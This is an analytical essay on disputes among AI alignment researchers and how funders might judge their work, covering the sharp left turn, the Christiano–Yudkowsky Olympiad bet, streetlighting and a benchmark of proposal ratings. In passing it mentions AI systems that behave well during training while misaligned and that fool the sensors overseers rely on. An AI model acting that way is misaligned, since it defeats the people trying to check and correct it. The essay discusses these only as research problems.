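Soares concluded in his dialogue that Truthful AI, a proposal to build AI systems that don't say false things, failed to engage with the hard problem. One of its researchers replied that it was never meant to solve that problem. They thought it could leave society better prepared for hard challenges and draw new people into related research. The researcher could not yet see the hard part clearly and feared that attacking it directly would miss the point, so they accepted that Soares might blame them for choosing other work, but not for misunderstanding the problem. This reply defends their choice of problem on their own assumptions, which Soares had not considered in the dialogue.

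### Christiano on how research makes progress

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replies to Yudkowsky's long published list of reasons for pessimism. He agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, that researchers drift towards whatever is tractable, and that relatively few people work on the problems that matter most. Christiano reaches this milder form of Yudkowsky's verdict while rejecting several of his premises, so the verdict does not depend entirely on the sharp left turn.

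He also accepts some of the reasoning behind the left turn. He thinks an AI system will learn an accurate picture of the world more reliably than it will learn a general habit of being nice. But he sees no reason to expect developers to align a weak system and then face a drastic leap to a very capable one, since they can keep training the system as its intelligence gradually rises. He considers Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp jumps unjustified and the comparison with evolution weak, because people can deliberately shape how they train an AI. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail far beyond it.

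Christiano's objections about research bear more directly on how to judge researchers. Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano agrees, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. He points to small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that nobody yet meets, and open theoretical questions. If he is right, a researcher's experimental record on today's models is evidence about their progress.

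Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky moves too easily from "this technique doesn't solve the problem" to "research on this technique won't help". To be confident that a programme will fail, a critic has to show that every version later researchers might try will fail, and refuting the current version isn't enough. Suppose there are ten possible versions, each with a 5% chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is

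1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If all ten would fail for the same reason, the chance stays near 5%. Soares thinks the sharp left turn is such a reason. So even when the two sides agree about a proposal's flaws, they can disagree sharply about whether to fund more work on it.

Christiano also questions Yudkowsky's judgment of what research can achieve. He says Yudkowsky bases his pessimism largely on his own attempts, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts correction is therefore weak evidence that no such formula exists. Christiano adds that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and that he expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry.

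Here Christiano uses his judgment of a researcher's execution to discount a premise. This is reasonable if the premise rests mainly on the researcher's experience, because a weaker researcher's failure is less evidence of how hard a problem is. But then the two judgments are not independent. A funder who thinks highly of MIRI's researchers should take their failures as stronger evidence that alignment is hard. That raises the value of working on it their way, or perhaps lowers it if the problem now looks hopeless.

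Some people who share part of Yudkowsky's outlook accept the complaint that he is overconfident. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* is by a theorist who expects jumps in AI progress and thinks Christiano's preferred methods rest on poorly understood foundations. The reviewer still has a good deal of sympathy with the charge that Yudkowsky makes confident claims based on vague arguments, and calls the Higgs prediction "incredibly biased". They also think prosaic researchers are often overconfident in the opposite direction, though Christiano less than most.

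### Pope on the evolution analogy

In 2023, Quintin Pope, who studies how human values form and how AI might acquire values similarly, put the chance of doom at about 5%. He was replying to a podcast in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Christiano had left open that alignment might be very hard, but Pope thinks the usual reasons for expecting it to be hard are mistaken.

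He argues that evolution could not have given people the goal of spreading their genes, because early humans had no such concept for it to reward. It also could not train them against a taste for ice cream, which didn't exist. Developers can show an AI system human values directly and penalise particular behaviour when they see it. The mismatch between human desires and reproduction is therefore poor evidence about what training will do to an AI.

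Pope also denies that new capabilities tend to break old alignment methods. For example, developers can apply training on human feedback to new kinds of network, and he expects any problems in combining the two to be ordinary engineering problems. Soares had dismissed a similar observation when he discussed Hubinger's plan, arguing that what holds today may not hold after the turn. Pope's evidence about past advances can't refute that argument, but it does mean that the claim that a break is coming needs more support.

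The two sides disagree about whether alignment would be harder or easier than Yudkowsky thinks if he is wrong. Yudkowsky expects it would be harder, because engineering projects rarely turn out easier than planned. The reviewer of Christiano's essay argues similarly that if a rocket's designers have overlooked something, the rocket is more likely to explode than to use less fuel. Pope replies that if Yudkowsky has misjudged how hard alignment is, it is probably easier than he believes. Each side may be right about a different kind of mistake. Overlooking a detail in a plan usually hurts the plan, but an error in the argument that almost all plans must fail makes success more likely. Pope claims to have found errors of the second kind.

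Like Christiano, Pope treats past predictions as evidence about judgment. Pope trusts Yudkowsky less on how hard neural networks will be to align because of Yudkowsky's old doubts about them.

### Granting the other side's premises

Yudkowsky did briefly grant an opponent's premises in the 2021 session. An anonymous participant said he was underrating the value of solving small problems. Yudkowsky answered that he would probably value small problems as much as the participant did if people had decades to solve them. He suspected that the participant expected AI to arrive later and thought alignment was easier. So he would rate much of the "desert" more highly if he shared its researchers' beliefs about time and difficulty.

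John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda rests on his suspicion that many different minds would arrive at the same concepts, which might let people find and use those concepts inside an AI. Soares doubts this and doesn't expect the agenda to succeed, but he praises Wentworth's choice of problem because, if the premise is right, success would solve a large part of the problem Soares worries about.

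He does not extend the same treatment to people who doubt the sharp left turn. He tells one of them that doubting it is fine and that he would like to hear why, but he never asks how good the person's plan would be if there were no turn. Several of his nine plans would plausibly do well in that case. He says a truthful AI would be nice to have, and his objection to Hubinger's plan rests mostly on what happens after the turn.

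Christiano is more willing to work within a pessimist's assumptions. He says his research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong, although he thinks much of the hope lies in easier cases. He agrees that if the problem is severe and arrives quickly, it would be much better to start with a plan that could work on paper. So he values theoretical work done in advance more when he grants Yudkowsky's premise. Granting it improves his opinion of Yudkowsky's list less, because he thinks an ARC report had already described, more carefully, at least ten technical difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty on the list.

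Pope mostly argues that the premises are false, and his case assumes that AI will keep resembling today's systems. Yudkowsky doubted that current methods would lead all the way to general AI. They may therefore have been making claims about different kinds of AI, and neither said much about how good the other's research would be if the other's assumptions about AI were right.

### Forecasting the Mathematical Olympiad

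Yudkowsky and Christiano had not reached agreement by arguing, so in 2021 they looked for predictions on which they differed, which was surprisingly hard. Yudkowsky suggested events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But if Yudkowsky was right, he could hardly win a bet on this before 2045 unless the world was about to end, so Christiano suggested paying him when the end looked close.

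Christiano and Yudkowsky found one usable question, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would win gold at it under exam conditions. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano had first thought gold was out of reach, but raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which by his rule was usually problem 6. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

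AI systems reached gold at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. OpenAI said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google's model also scored 35 out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 and failing problem 6 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). According to a later comment on his post, Christiano confirmed that the forecast had resolved in favour of gold.

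Two common ways of scoring the forecasts favour Yudkowsky. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event that happened, the Brier score is (1 − p)² and the surprise in bits is −log₂ p. Lower is better for both.

| | Probability of gold | Brier score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 bits |
| Someone who said 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit |

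Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit because he gave gold twice the probability. Neither did well, since both thought gold unlikely. If there had been no gold, Christiano would have beaten Yudkowsky by only about an eighth of a bit. Christiano's separate forecast did better, because neither model solved problem 6.

Taken at face value, one bit of evidence means that a reader who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano on questions like this. Christiano proposed that rule but then withdrew it as a recommendation, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. There was only one such result, whereas ten independent ones, each taken at face value, would raise his weight relative to Christiano's a thousandfold.

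### What the forecast tested

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. That would move him substantially towards Yudkowsky's view of the pace. In June 2022 he had also guessed that if Yudkowsky had been making predictions for the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people like Christiano. But Yudkowsky did better on the one question for which they had recorded predictions.

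But he also warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether AI progress is continuous, because there was almost no earlier trend in Olympiad mathematics to extrapolate and companies had invested little in proving theorems. A field can advance quickly when it first receives investment, even if the underlying technology doesn't change suddenly. In a 2025 statement on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected over four years. He had underestimated the pace, but not by enough to refute his general view.

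The contest was also a noisy test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes this to bad luck with the problems. The five that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved by then, though it has since solved far harder mathematics. With somewhat different problems, the same models could have missed gold or looked much more impressive. Christiano had expected that gold, if it came, would probably come in an easy year and from a traditional theorem prover. OpenAI instead used a general language model, and that choice is arguably more informative about AI as a whole than the medal is.

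None of this tests how hard alignment is. A forecast can test that only if the two sides predict different results, and they often don't. Soares complained that people wanted to wait and see whether language models had unusual trouble with ethical questions. His theory didn't imply such trouble, and he expected little more warning before the sharp left turn than people already had. If both sides are equally confident that next year's models will behave better than this year's, better behaviour won't be evidence for either side, just as it hasn't settled the disagreement between Hubinger and Leike.

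That makes the left turn very hard to test before it happens, though it could still be true. Christiano replies that if Yudkowsky's intuitions really come from twenty years of evidence, they should produce better predictions about something, and he offered to forecast any question Yudkowsky chose. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's confidence. A funder could adapt it by asking applicants what they expect to see in the next two years that a rival camp doesn't. The answer wouldn't settle whether an applicant is right about superintelligence, but it would show whether they know which of their premises can be tested with current evidence.

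Yudkowsky's practical conclusion has since become less favourable to research of any kind. In a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, he denied expecting theorists to solve alignment on paper. He thinks neither clever theory nor experiments on weak, safe systems will be enough, and that humanity should back off and make people more intelligent before it tries again. In 2025 he and Soares published a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Someone who accepts this view would assign close to zero value to both theoretical and experimental work in the world where alignment is hard, however well it was done. She could still tell good researchers from bad ones, but this would hardly affect whom she funded.

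## Theorists and experimenters on each other's work

Unlike Yudkowsky, most alignment researchers have not given up on research. They favour either theory or experiment, and some on each side have a low opinion of the other's work.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI's alignment researchers later that year, reviewed the main alignment research directions and found almost nobody working on what he saw as the core problem, which was how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He called Paul Christiano the most respected alignment researcher in most circles and credited him with useful ideas. But Christiano was by then working on "heuristic arguments", a formal way of reasoning about what a neural network will do when a full proof is out of reach. Aschenbrenner described this as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs". He was sceptical because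 progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often guided by crude tricks and intuition, and he expected alignment to progress the same way.

John Wentworth, the theorist behind the natural abstractions agenda, made nearly the opposite complaint in December 2024. *The Field of AI Alignment* begins with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most people in AI safety are "streetlighting", or working on easy problems instead of ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, but refers readers to his own earlier critiques and to Soares's review of other people's agendas, and then asks how the field got into this state.

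Aschenbrenner and Wentworth agree that most alignment research misses the core difficulty. Aschenbrenner wasn't satisfied with the experimenters either. He expected training on human feedback to fail for superhuman systems, and he thought the companies' plan of improvising with the help of AI should be a fallback. He wanted researchers to think hard about which methods might still work on superhuman systems and then test those methods on current ones. Wentworth says he doesn't mean that only theorists make headway.

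Aschenbrenner's doubt about Christiano rests on an analogy with the history of deep learning, not on how well Christiano does mathematics. The analogy could fail, because people trying to make models more capable could see quickly whether a trick worked, but people trying to align models won't always be able to if Hubinger is right that a misaligned model may behave well during training.

The wider historical record is inconclusive. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2017 that inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them, citing the steam engine, which preceded thermodynamics. In a later discussion of alignment, one commenter objected that James Watt's engine had drawn on Joseph Black's research on heat, but conceded that Black was more of an experimenter than a theorist in the modern sense.

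### Alice, Bob and the next grant

Wentworth explains streetlighting mainly as a selection effect, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when it could fool the sensors people use to check on it. Christiano's group posed this problem, one of the ideas Aschenbrenner praised. Alice comes to understand why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and carries on. Funders can see his results, so they keep paying him.

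Neither of them has to be foolish or dishonest for this to happen. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly see whether that progress matters for human survival. If they reward what they can see, most of the field will end up working on easy problems.

To illustrate how strong the effect could be, suppose there are 400 newcomers (an invented number), 200 strong researchers and 200 weak ones. Half of each group choose a hard problem and half choose an easy one. A funder renews the grant of anyone who has results.

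| | Chance of visible output per grant | Still funded after one grant | Still funded after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong researchers, hard problem | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| 100 weak researchers, hard problem | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 100 strong researchers, easy problem | 90% | 90 | 81 |
| 100 weak researchers, easy problem | 60% | 60 | 36 |

After two grants, about 4 people still work on the hard problem and 117 on the easy one, although the two groups started out equal in size and ability. The funder has kept 36 weak researchers and lost 96 of the 100 strong ones who chose the hard problem.

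Output is still evidence of ability here, but much weaker evidence than it seems. After the first grant, 63% of the people with output are strong, compared with 40% of those without. An assessor who ignores the choice of problem would therefore think Bob considerably more likely than Alice to be strong. The gap shrinks if she takes that choice into account, because 60% of the people with output on the easy problem are strong, compared with 46% of those without output on the hard problem. Output on the hard problem is the best evidence of ability, since 80% of the people who have it are strong.

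Counting a researcher's results doesn't fully separate execution from worldview, even though it requires no opinion about AI. A researcher's premises help determine which problem they choose, and the problem partly determines how many results they will have after six months. An assessor who counts results therefore favours premises that lead to easy problems, perhaps without knowing it.

### What to measure instead of output

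An assessor using conditional assessment could limit the comparison to Alice and other people who have tried ELK. But few people work on the hardest problems, so there may be nobody to compare her with.

She could also judge what Alice learned. In Wentworth's story, Alice leaves with a much better understanding of why ELK is hard. Alice could write down which approaches she tried, where each one failed, and whether the failures had a common cause. Someone else who knows the problem could then say whether the account is right and whether it would have saved them time. Several people who discussed Wentworth's essay wanted more researchers to publish failures. One recalled that cognitive neuroscientists had wasted much effort on studies that others had already tried and never reported.

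Wentworth simply stipulates that Alice is correct to give up, and such a write-up is also the only way to check this. One commenter thought he was far too confident about both ELK and debate. The known objections to them concern the worst case, and in this commenter's view they don't rule out a patchwork of imperfect methods. The commenter added that people often conclude a problem is hopeless when they have only reached the first obstacle. A funder who renewed every grant that ended in an eloquent account of failure would therefore risk rewarding researchers who gave up too early.

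For Bob, the assessor could use a test that Wentworth proposed in the discussion: whether a piece of work is general enough to stay relevant once somebody has solved the rest of the problem, since solving the rest will change several other things in ways nobody can yet predict. Bob can answer this on his own premises by saying which features of his toy experiment the result depends on, and which of those he expects a more capable system to share. If he has never thought about it, that is a fault even for someone who believes in debate.

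Longer grants would help as well. A junior researcher in the discussion said that they had spent too long producing papers, and would have stopped earlier if short grants hadn't required visible progress. A commenter who runs or represents MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, wanted some of these researchers to have one or two years of funding without a deadline every six months. But a longer grant only postpones the assessment. Another commenter pointed out that good work can go years without visible progress. If so, funders will struggle to decide whom to support, and the commenter had no solution.

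### Whether working on tractable problems is a mistake

Wentworth says that the selection effect would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones. To show that the field has gone wrong, he also needs the claim that the easy work doesn't help, which he takes as given.

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation. Theorists disagree about what the hard part of alignment is. The lists of core problems that Wentworth links to differ from one another, and Christiano published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. Most people's view of the problem must therefore be wrong, so someone who insists on attacking the "real" difficulty may spend years on the wrong thing. Kwa guesses that persisting with doomed approaches has done about as much damage as streetlighting.

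The joke about the keys leaves out this uncertainty, because the drunk knows he lost them in the park. Suppose instead that he thinks there is a 20% chance they are under the light and an 80% chance they are in the park. If he searches the right place, he has a 90% chance of finding them under the light but only a 5% chance in the dark park. Searching under the light therefore has a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance of success, while searching the park has a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% chance. He should search under the light even though the keys are probably in the park. If he were certain they were in the park, he would have no chance of finding them under the light and should search the park instead.

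Wentworth is close to certain and Kwa isn't, so they could agree about how good Bob is and still disagree about whether to fund him.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, accepts that most prosaic work is streetlighting but doubts that this discredits the field. He says that most work in any field is bad, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. He also thinks it is hard to recognise the first step towards a solution. Critics of early language models said that neural networks only imitated the surface of language, and many academics had little interest in GPT-2, which turned out to be on the path to far more capable systems. Interpretability may be in a similar position now, or it may be a dead end.

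Wentworth accepted that most work everywhere is bad, but he complained that in alignment the bad work also attracts the most followers. He made a large exception for interpretability, which he doesn't count as prosaic alignment. If the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have, he would call interpretability plausibly on track to handle the core problems. So "most" in his original charge refers to less work than a reader would assume.

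Other people's views also depend on how much time is left. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theorists behind logical induction, more or less agrees that many people solving easy problems is a good way to open up a new science. He even thinks the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve alignment that way. He objects only because he thinks it would take far too long, and because he believes alignment requires understanding aspects of the mind that nobody has yet conceived of. Another commenter argued that if advanced AI is at most about five years away, only work within the present paradigm can matter, because companies won't have time to adopt a new one. Both arguments are reasonable, so even agreeing on how much time is left wouldn't settle the choice between theory and experiment.

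### From the wrong problem to the wrong people

Wentworth thinks selection explains only part of this, because he sees newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. He describes a third invented researcher, Carol, who is studying ELK when she notices how much trouble sensor tampering causes. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to start, recoils, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, perhaps by saying that the easier version is still useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest.

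Something like this does seem to happen. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people had to plan complete solutions to levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You before making a move. Participants reportedly kept introducing an assumption that made the puzzle simpler and insisting that it was impossible otherwise. Those puzzles have known solutions, so the organiser could tell who had assumed the difficulty away. Alignment has no known solution, so Carol's justification might be a rationalisation or it might be true. Leike, for instance, defends at length the plan to have AI systems finish the research.

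In Wentworth's experience, some people do see a way to start on the hard problems, most notably physicists. He had in mind the sort of people who attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He blames the shortage of such people mainly on recruitment through student clubs belonging to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. He says these clubs attract fairly ordinary science students from fairly ordinary universities, who aren't skilled enough to see where to start. He puts the required level at roughly that of a physics postdoc. He has only an undergraduate degree himself and says that skill matters rather than the certificate, but he says doctorates in almost all other technical fields, including machine learning, don't give comparable general skill.

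He later explained that he had chosen physicists mostly for how much applied mathematics they know, and less for raw intelligence. He thinks people usually start making progress on a problem by noticing that it resembles something they already have tools for. The commenter aysja doubted that this was the scarce ability. In aysja's view, a field without an established method needs people who can judge for themselves what makes sense, invent new concepts and tolerate years of confusion, as Einstein did for about a decade before his first great results.

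Kwa counts the background of MATS trainees among several verifiable things that Wentworth got wrong. The commenter from MATS reported that only about 20% of trainees in the last four or so rounds were undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses and two websites.

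These figures are good evidence against Wentworth's account of where new researchers come from, at least for one important programme. They don't show that he is wrong about skill, since a working software engineer may know no more applied mathematics than a student does. To find out, someone would have to test whether people above his threshold do better. Wentworth's essay doesn't describe such a test, and one commenter asked whether anyone had given the core problems to physics postdocs to see if they made headway.

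His own selection argument also applies to his evidence from the conference. Physicists who looked at these problems and saw no way to start, or who decided they weren't the core problems, had little reason to attend a conference for people working on them. Those who did attend would seem to have traction whether or not physicists in general have more of it than other people.

Wentworth can recognise traction only by his own view of what the hard problems are. A very able person who thinks the core difficulty lies elsewhere will work on something else, and to Wentworth that will look like Carol's flinch. He will then have a low opinion of that person's ability when they actually disagree about premises.

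The inference isn't always a bad one. Suppose an assessor believes that a certain problem is the crucial one. If she is right, an able researcher would recognise this 60% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. If she is wrong, either would come to believe it only 10% of the time. She meets a researcher whom she considers equally likely to be able or weak, and he doesn't think the problem is crucial. If she is certain of her premise, the probability that he is able falls to

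0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.31

If she gives her premise only a 50% chance of being true, an able researcher would disagree with her with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and the probability that he is able falls only to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.9), or about 0.42. His disagreement is some evidence that he is weak, but she can't rely on it more than on her premise.

The researcher's disagreement can also count against her premise. If she already knows from his earlier work that he is able, his disagreement lowers the probability of her premise from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.65, or about 0.31. Christiano, for example, wrote a paper on logic with MIRI's researchers in 2013 that a logic professor has since described as groundbreaking, and he later became the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment. In a thinly disguised story about an AI company, Wentworth calls "Paul" clearly smart and suggests that the company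 adopted a distorted version of Paul's views because that version was compatible with racing ahead.

Aschenbrenner started from the opposite premises and reached a milder conclusion about researchers' ability. He said OpenAI's handful of alignment researchers were not its most legendary ones, and he wanted to bring in the best people from machine learning. So each man proposes to recruit from the discipline whose methods he trusts. A funder who asked either of them to rate the field's talent would mostly learn which methods he prefers.

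### Replies from other researchers

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise the conference the essay praised, was flattered but didn't like seeing the conference drawn into what he called "an alignment culture war". He believes that mathematical research on alignment is neglected and may be crucial. He also thinks research on debate and other forms of supervision is vitally important, and that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays do. He admits that theory may produce useful results too late or not at all. If there are useful results, he expects them to come from engaging with ordinary experimental work.

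In a separate comment he parodied Wentworth's story about the AI company. In the parody, a researcher named John has to choose between engaging carefully with other people's work and dismissing it provocatively, and he dismisses it because that doesn't require understanding it. The underlying complaint is about execution, since criticising research without studying it is poor work whatever one believes about AI. Gietelink Oldenziel's position also shows that someone can prefer theory without thinking poorly of experimenters.

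Benson-Tilsen said he was confident that most people in the field don't understand the main obstacles to alignment, because he had talked to many of them and seen what they chose to work on. When told that researchers in these areas understood the problem very well, he answered, "I don't believe you." His conversations may be good evidence, but the choice of research is weaker evidence, because someone could understand an obstacle perfectly and still think it unlikely to arise, or think that somebody else is better placed to remove it.

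Another commenter, who knew researchers at several safety organisations, including Christiano's, proposed a way to test Wentworth's claim. The commenter thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that made sense for the main problem. They argued that these researchers were clever and cared about the outcome, so they would want to know if their work were obviously useless, and Wentworth should be able to convince them. The commenter was fairly sure that he couldn't. Flinching might explain why people reject criticism of their own projects, but it would be more surprising if they also rejected sound criticism of everybody else's.

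Benson-Tilsen replied that a flinch can distort more than one belief. Someone attached to the idea of confining an AI may refuse to believe that any AI could become extremely capable, and will then miss the flaws in other plans that depend on the same belief. This is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because agreeing with Wentworth's criticism counts as confirming it and disagreeing counts as flinching. An outsider could learn more by giving both sides the kind of ideological Turing test that Soares mentioned, which would at least separate people who don't understand the obstacle from people who understand it and disagree.

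About a year later, readers of LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, reviewed it in an annual assessment of older posts. Kwa gave it −4 points. He agreed that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy, but said 80% of the essay read like someone who prefers physics-style approaches complaining that the average researcher has different taste. A second reviewer disliked essays that attribute disagreement to the other side's mental defects, and found "recruit smarter people" an uninteresting remedy.

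A third reviewer gave it +4 and found many parts insightful, including the accounts of streetlighting, recruitment and flinching, but rejected the idea that researchers must confront the central problem. The reviewer thought people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, because the field should aim at deep scientific understanding and not only at solving one problem. On that view, asking whether Bob is facing the hard problem is the wrong way to assess him, regardless of how easy his problem is.

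### Researchers who criticise their own camp

Criticism from inside a camp is useful to an assessor because the critic often shares the camp's premises. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist MIRI once supported, liked much of Wentworth's essay and still thinks any serious approach to alignment needs the broad goals of agent foundations. But she said MIRI had been poorly organised and something of an echo chamber, and had neglected earlier research out of hubris. These complaints are about how MIRI did its research, and someone who thinks agent foundations is worthless could accept all of them.

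Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in the field but now works on it. In *What just happened?*, part of a series he published in 2026, he argues that prosaic alignment became a way to justify almost any work that made AI more capable.

Ngo grants that Christiano's forecasts were good. AI has progressed more gradually than Yudkowsky expected, and companies have come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But Ngo disagrees with Christiano about what theory is good for. He thinks both MIRI and Christiano treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building a safe AI from scratch, whereas he hopes to use it to align the neural networks that companies are building anyway.

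He calls OpenAI's early work on training language models with human feedback impressive engineering, but objects that a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same, so the better the researchers were at this work, the more they sped up AI. Christiano has argued that this training mattered little to the success of ChatGPT, because ordinary training on good conversations would have had a similar effect. Ngo replies that human raters preferred a small model trained on feedback to a model more than a hundred times its size trained without it.

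He also accuses people in the camp, himself included, of deceiving themselves about why they were doing the work. Years earlier he had downvoted a post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and he now thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. The accusation concerns honesty about motives rather than results, so a funder who believed it might trust the researchers' experiments but still distrust their account of why the experiments help.

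Ngo thinks the field is about to repeat the mistake. According to a reply titled *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, his list of current errors includes alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially building automated alignment researchers. Leike plans to build them, and once again the objection would apply however well his team did it.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected that Ngo's series was too kind to MIRI, which had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo answered that this plan at least failed harmlessly, because its first step was to understand agency and MIRI never got past it. Another reader thought events had vindicated the experimenters, and named several lines of technical work that seemed real to her, including mathematical theories of how networks learn and of what an agent is.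 Ngo liked the same work but disagreed that the experimenters deserved the credit, pointing out that none of it required hands-on experiments with language models and that some of it was agent foundations by his definition.

An early contributor to agent foundations was more critical of it than most experimenters would be, calling it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems now being developed. This person clearly has the skill to see where progress is possible, and still doubts that the field is relevant to alignment. Ngo moved in the other direction, taking up agent foundations despite lacking a strong mathematical background. He attributes the change to the arguments in his series, not to new technical ability. Before the change, Wentworth's account would have suggested that Ngo wasn't skilled enough to see why the theory mattered.

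## How far safety researchers agree when they rate proposals and arguments

If theorists and experimenters think poorly of each other's work mainly because their premises differ, researchers within one camp should mostly agree about which projects are good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected ratings for *TASTE* that help to check this. They wanted to know whether AI models can judge research proposals, so they first had to find out how well researchers agree with one another.

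### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The ten researchers had six months to four years of experience in empirical AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the 135 short proposals they rated, three for each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from proposals that people wrote for Anthropic's four-month research fellowship.

Four researchers rated the three proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). They also scored the high-level idea (the problem, the question and the intended result) and the approach separately, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, with an hour for every five questions, and each researcher revised their own scores.

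The high-level score roughly rates the choice of problem, and the approach score rates how well the researcher has planned the execution. A grantmaker who rejects an applicant's premises would want to know whether researchers agree more about the approach than about the idea. Baig and colleagues do not report this, even in their appendices, because they calculate agreement only for the overall score. They told raters that the other two scores were less important and usually go together, so raters may not have judged them very independently. Other AI safety researchers could still compare agreement on the two scores by requesting the ratings.

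### Agreement before and after filtering

The team estimated agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. They left out ties, so guessing would give about 50% agreement. The table gives the results for proposals that answered the same question.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
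|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Similarly, the methodology ratings from Mahoney's referees barely correlated. Discussion did not help overall. After it, only the strongly confident judgments were clearly better than chance, and they made up about a fifth of the comparisons.

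Baig and colleagues think the discussions added information, because averaging a confident researcher's first scores with their partner's gave agreement of only 57%. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The rise from 59% to 68% could easily be chance, since there were only about 60 to 70 comparisons at each stage. One researcher also supplied about half of the comparisons behind the 68%.

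For the final benchmark, the team kept only strongly confident judgments made after discussion, where the researcher's overall scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. They also added pairs of proposals that answered different questions, and limited each proposal to ten pairs. They estimate 77% agreement on the resulting 92 pairs.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew one score at random for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. They then checked whether the two scores put the proposals in the same order as the first researcher's scores. Estimated agreement was 77% across the whole benchmark, and agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. When the team removed every pair containing one of the four most common proposals, the estimate for the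 whole benchmark fell to about 70%.

The 77% doesn't tell a funder how often two reviewers would agree about a random pair of applications. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher finds it independently with the same probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% implies a q of about 0.62, so even a researcher who was always right would agree with such colleagues only 62% of the time. The team did not filter the colleagues by confidence, so selecting more reliable researchers could hardly have raised agreement to 77% by itself. The confidence filter must also have selected easier comparisons, where most people can see which proposal is better. A funder's hardest decisions are usually about applications close to the cut-off, and this filter would remove most of those.

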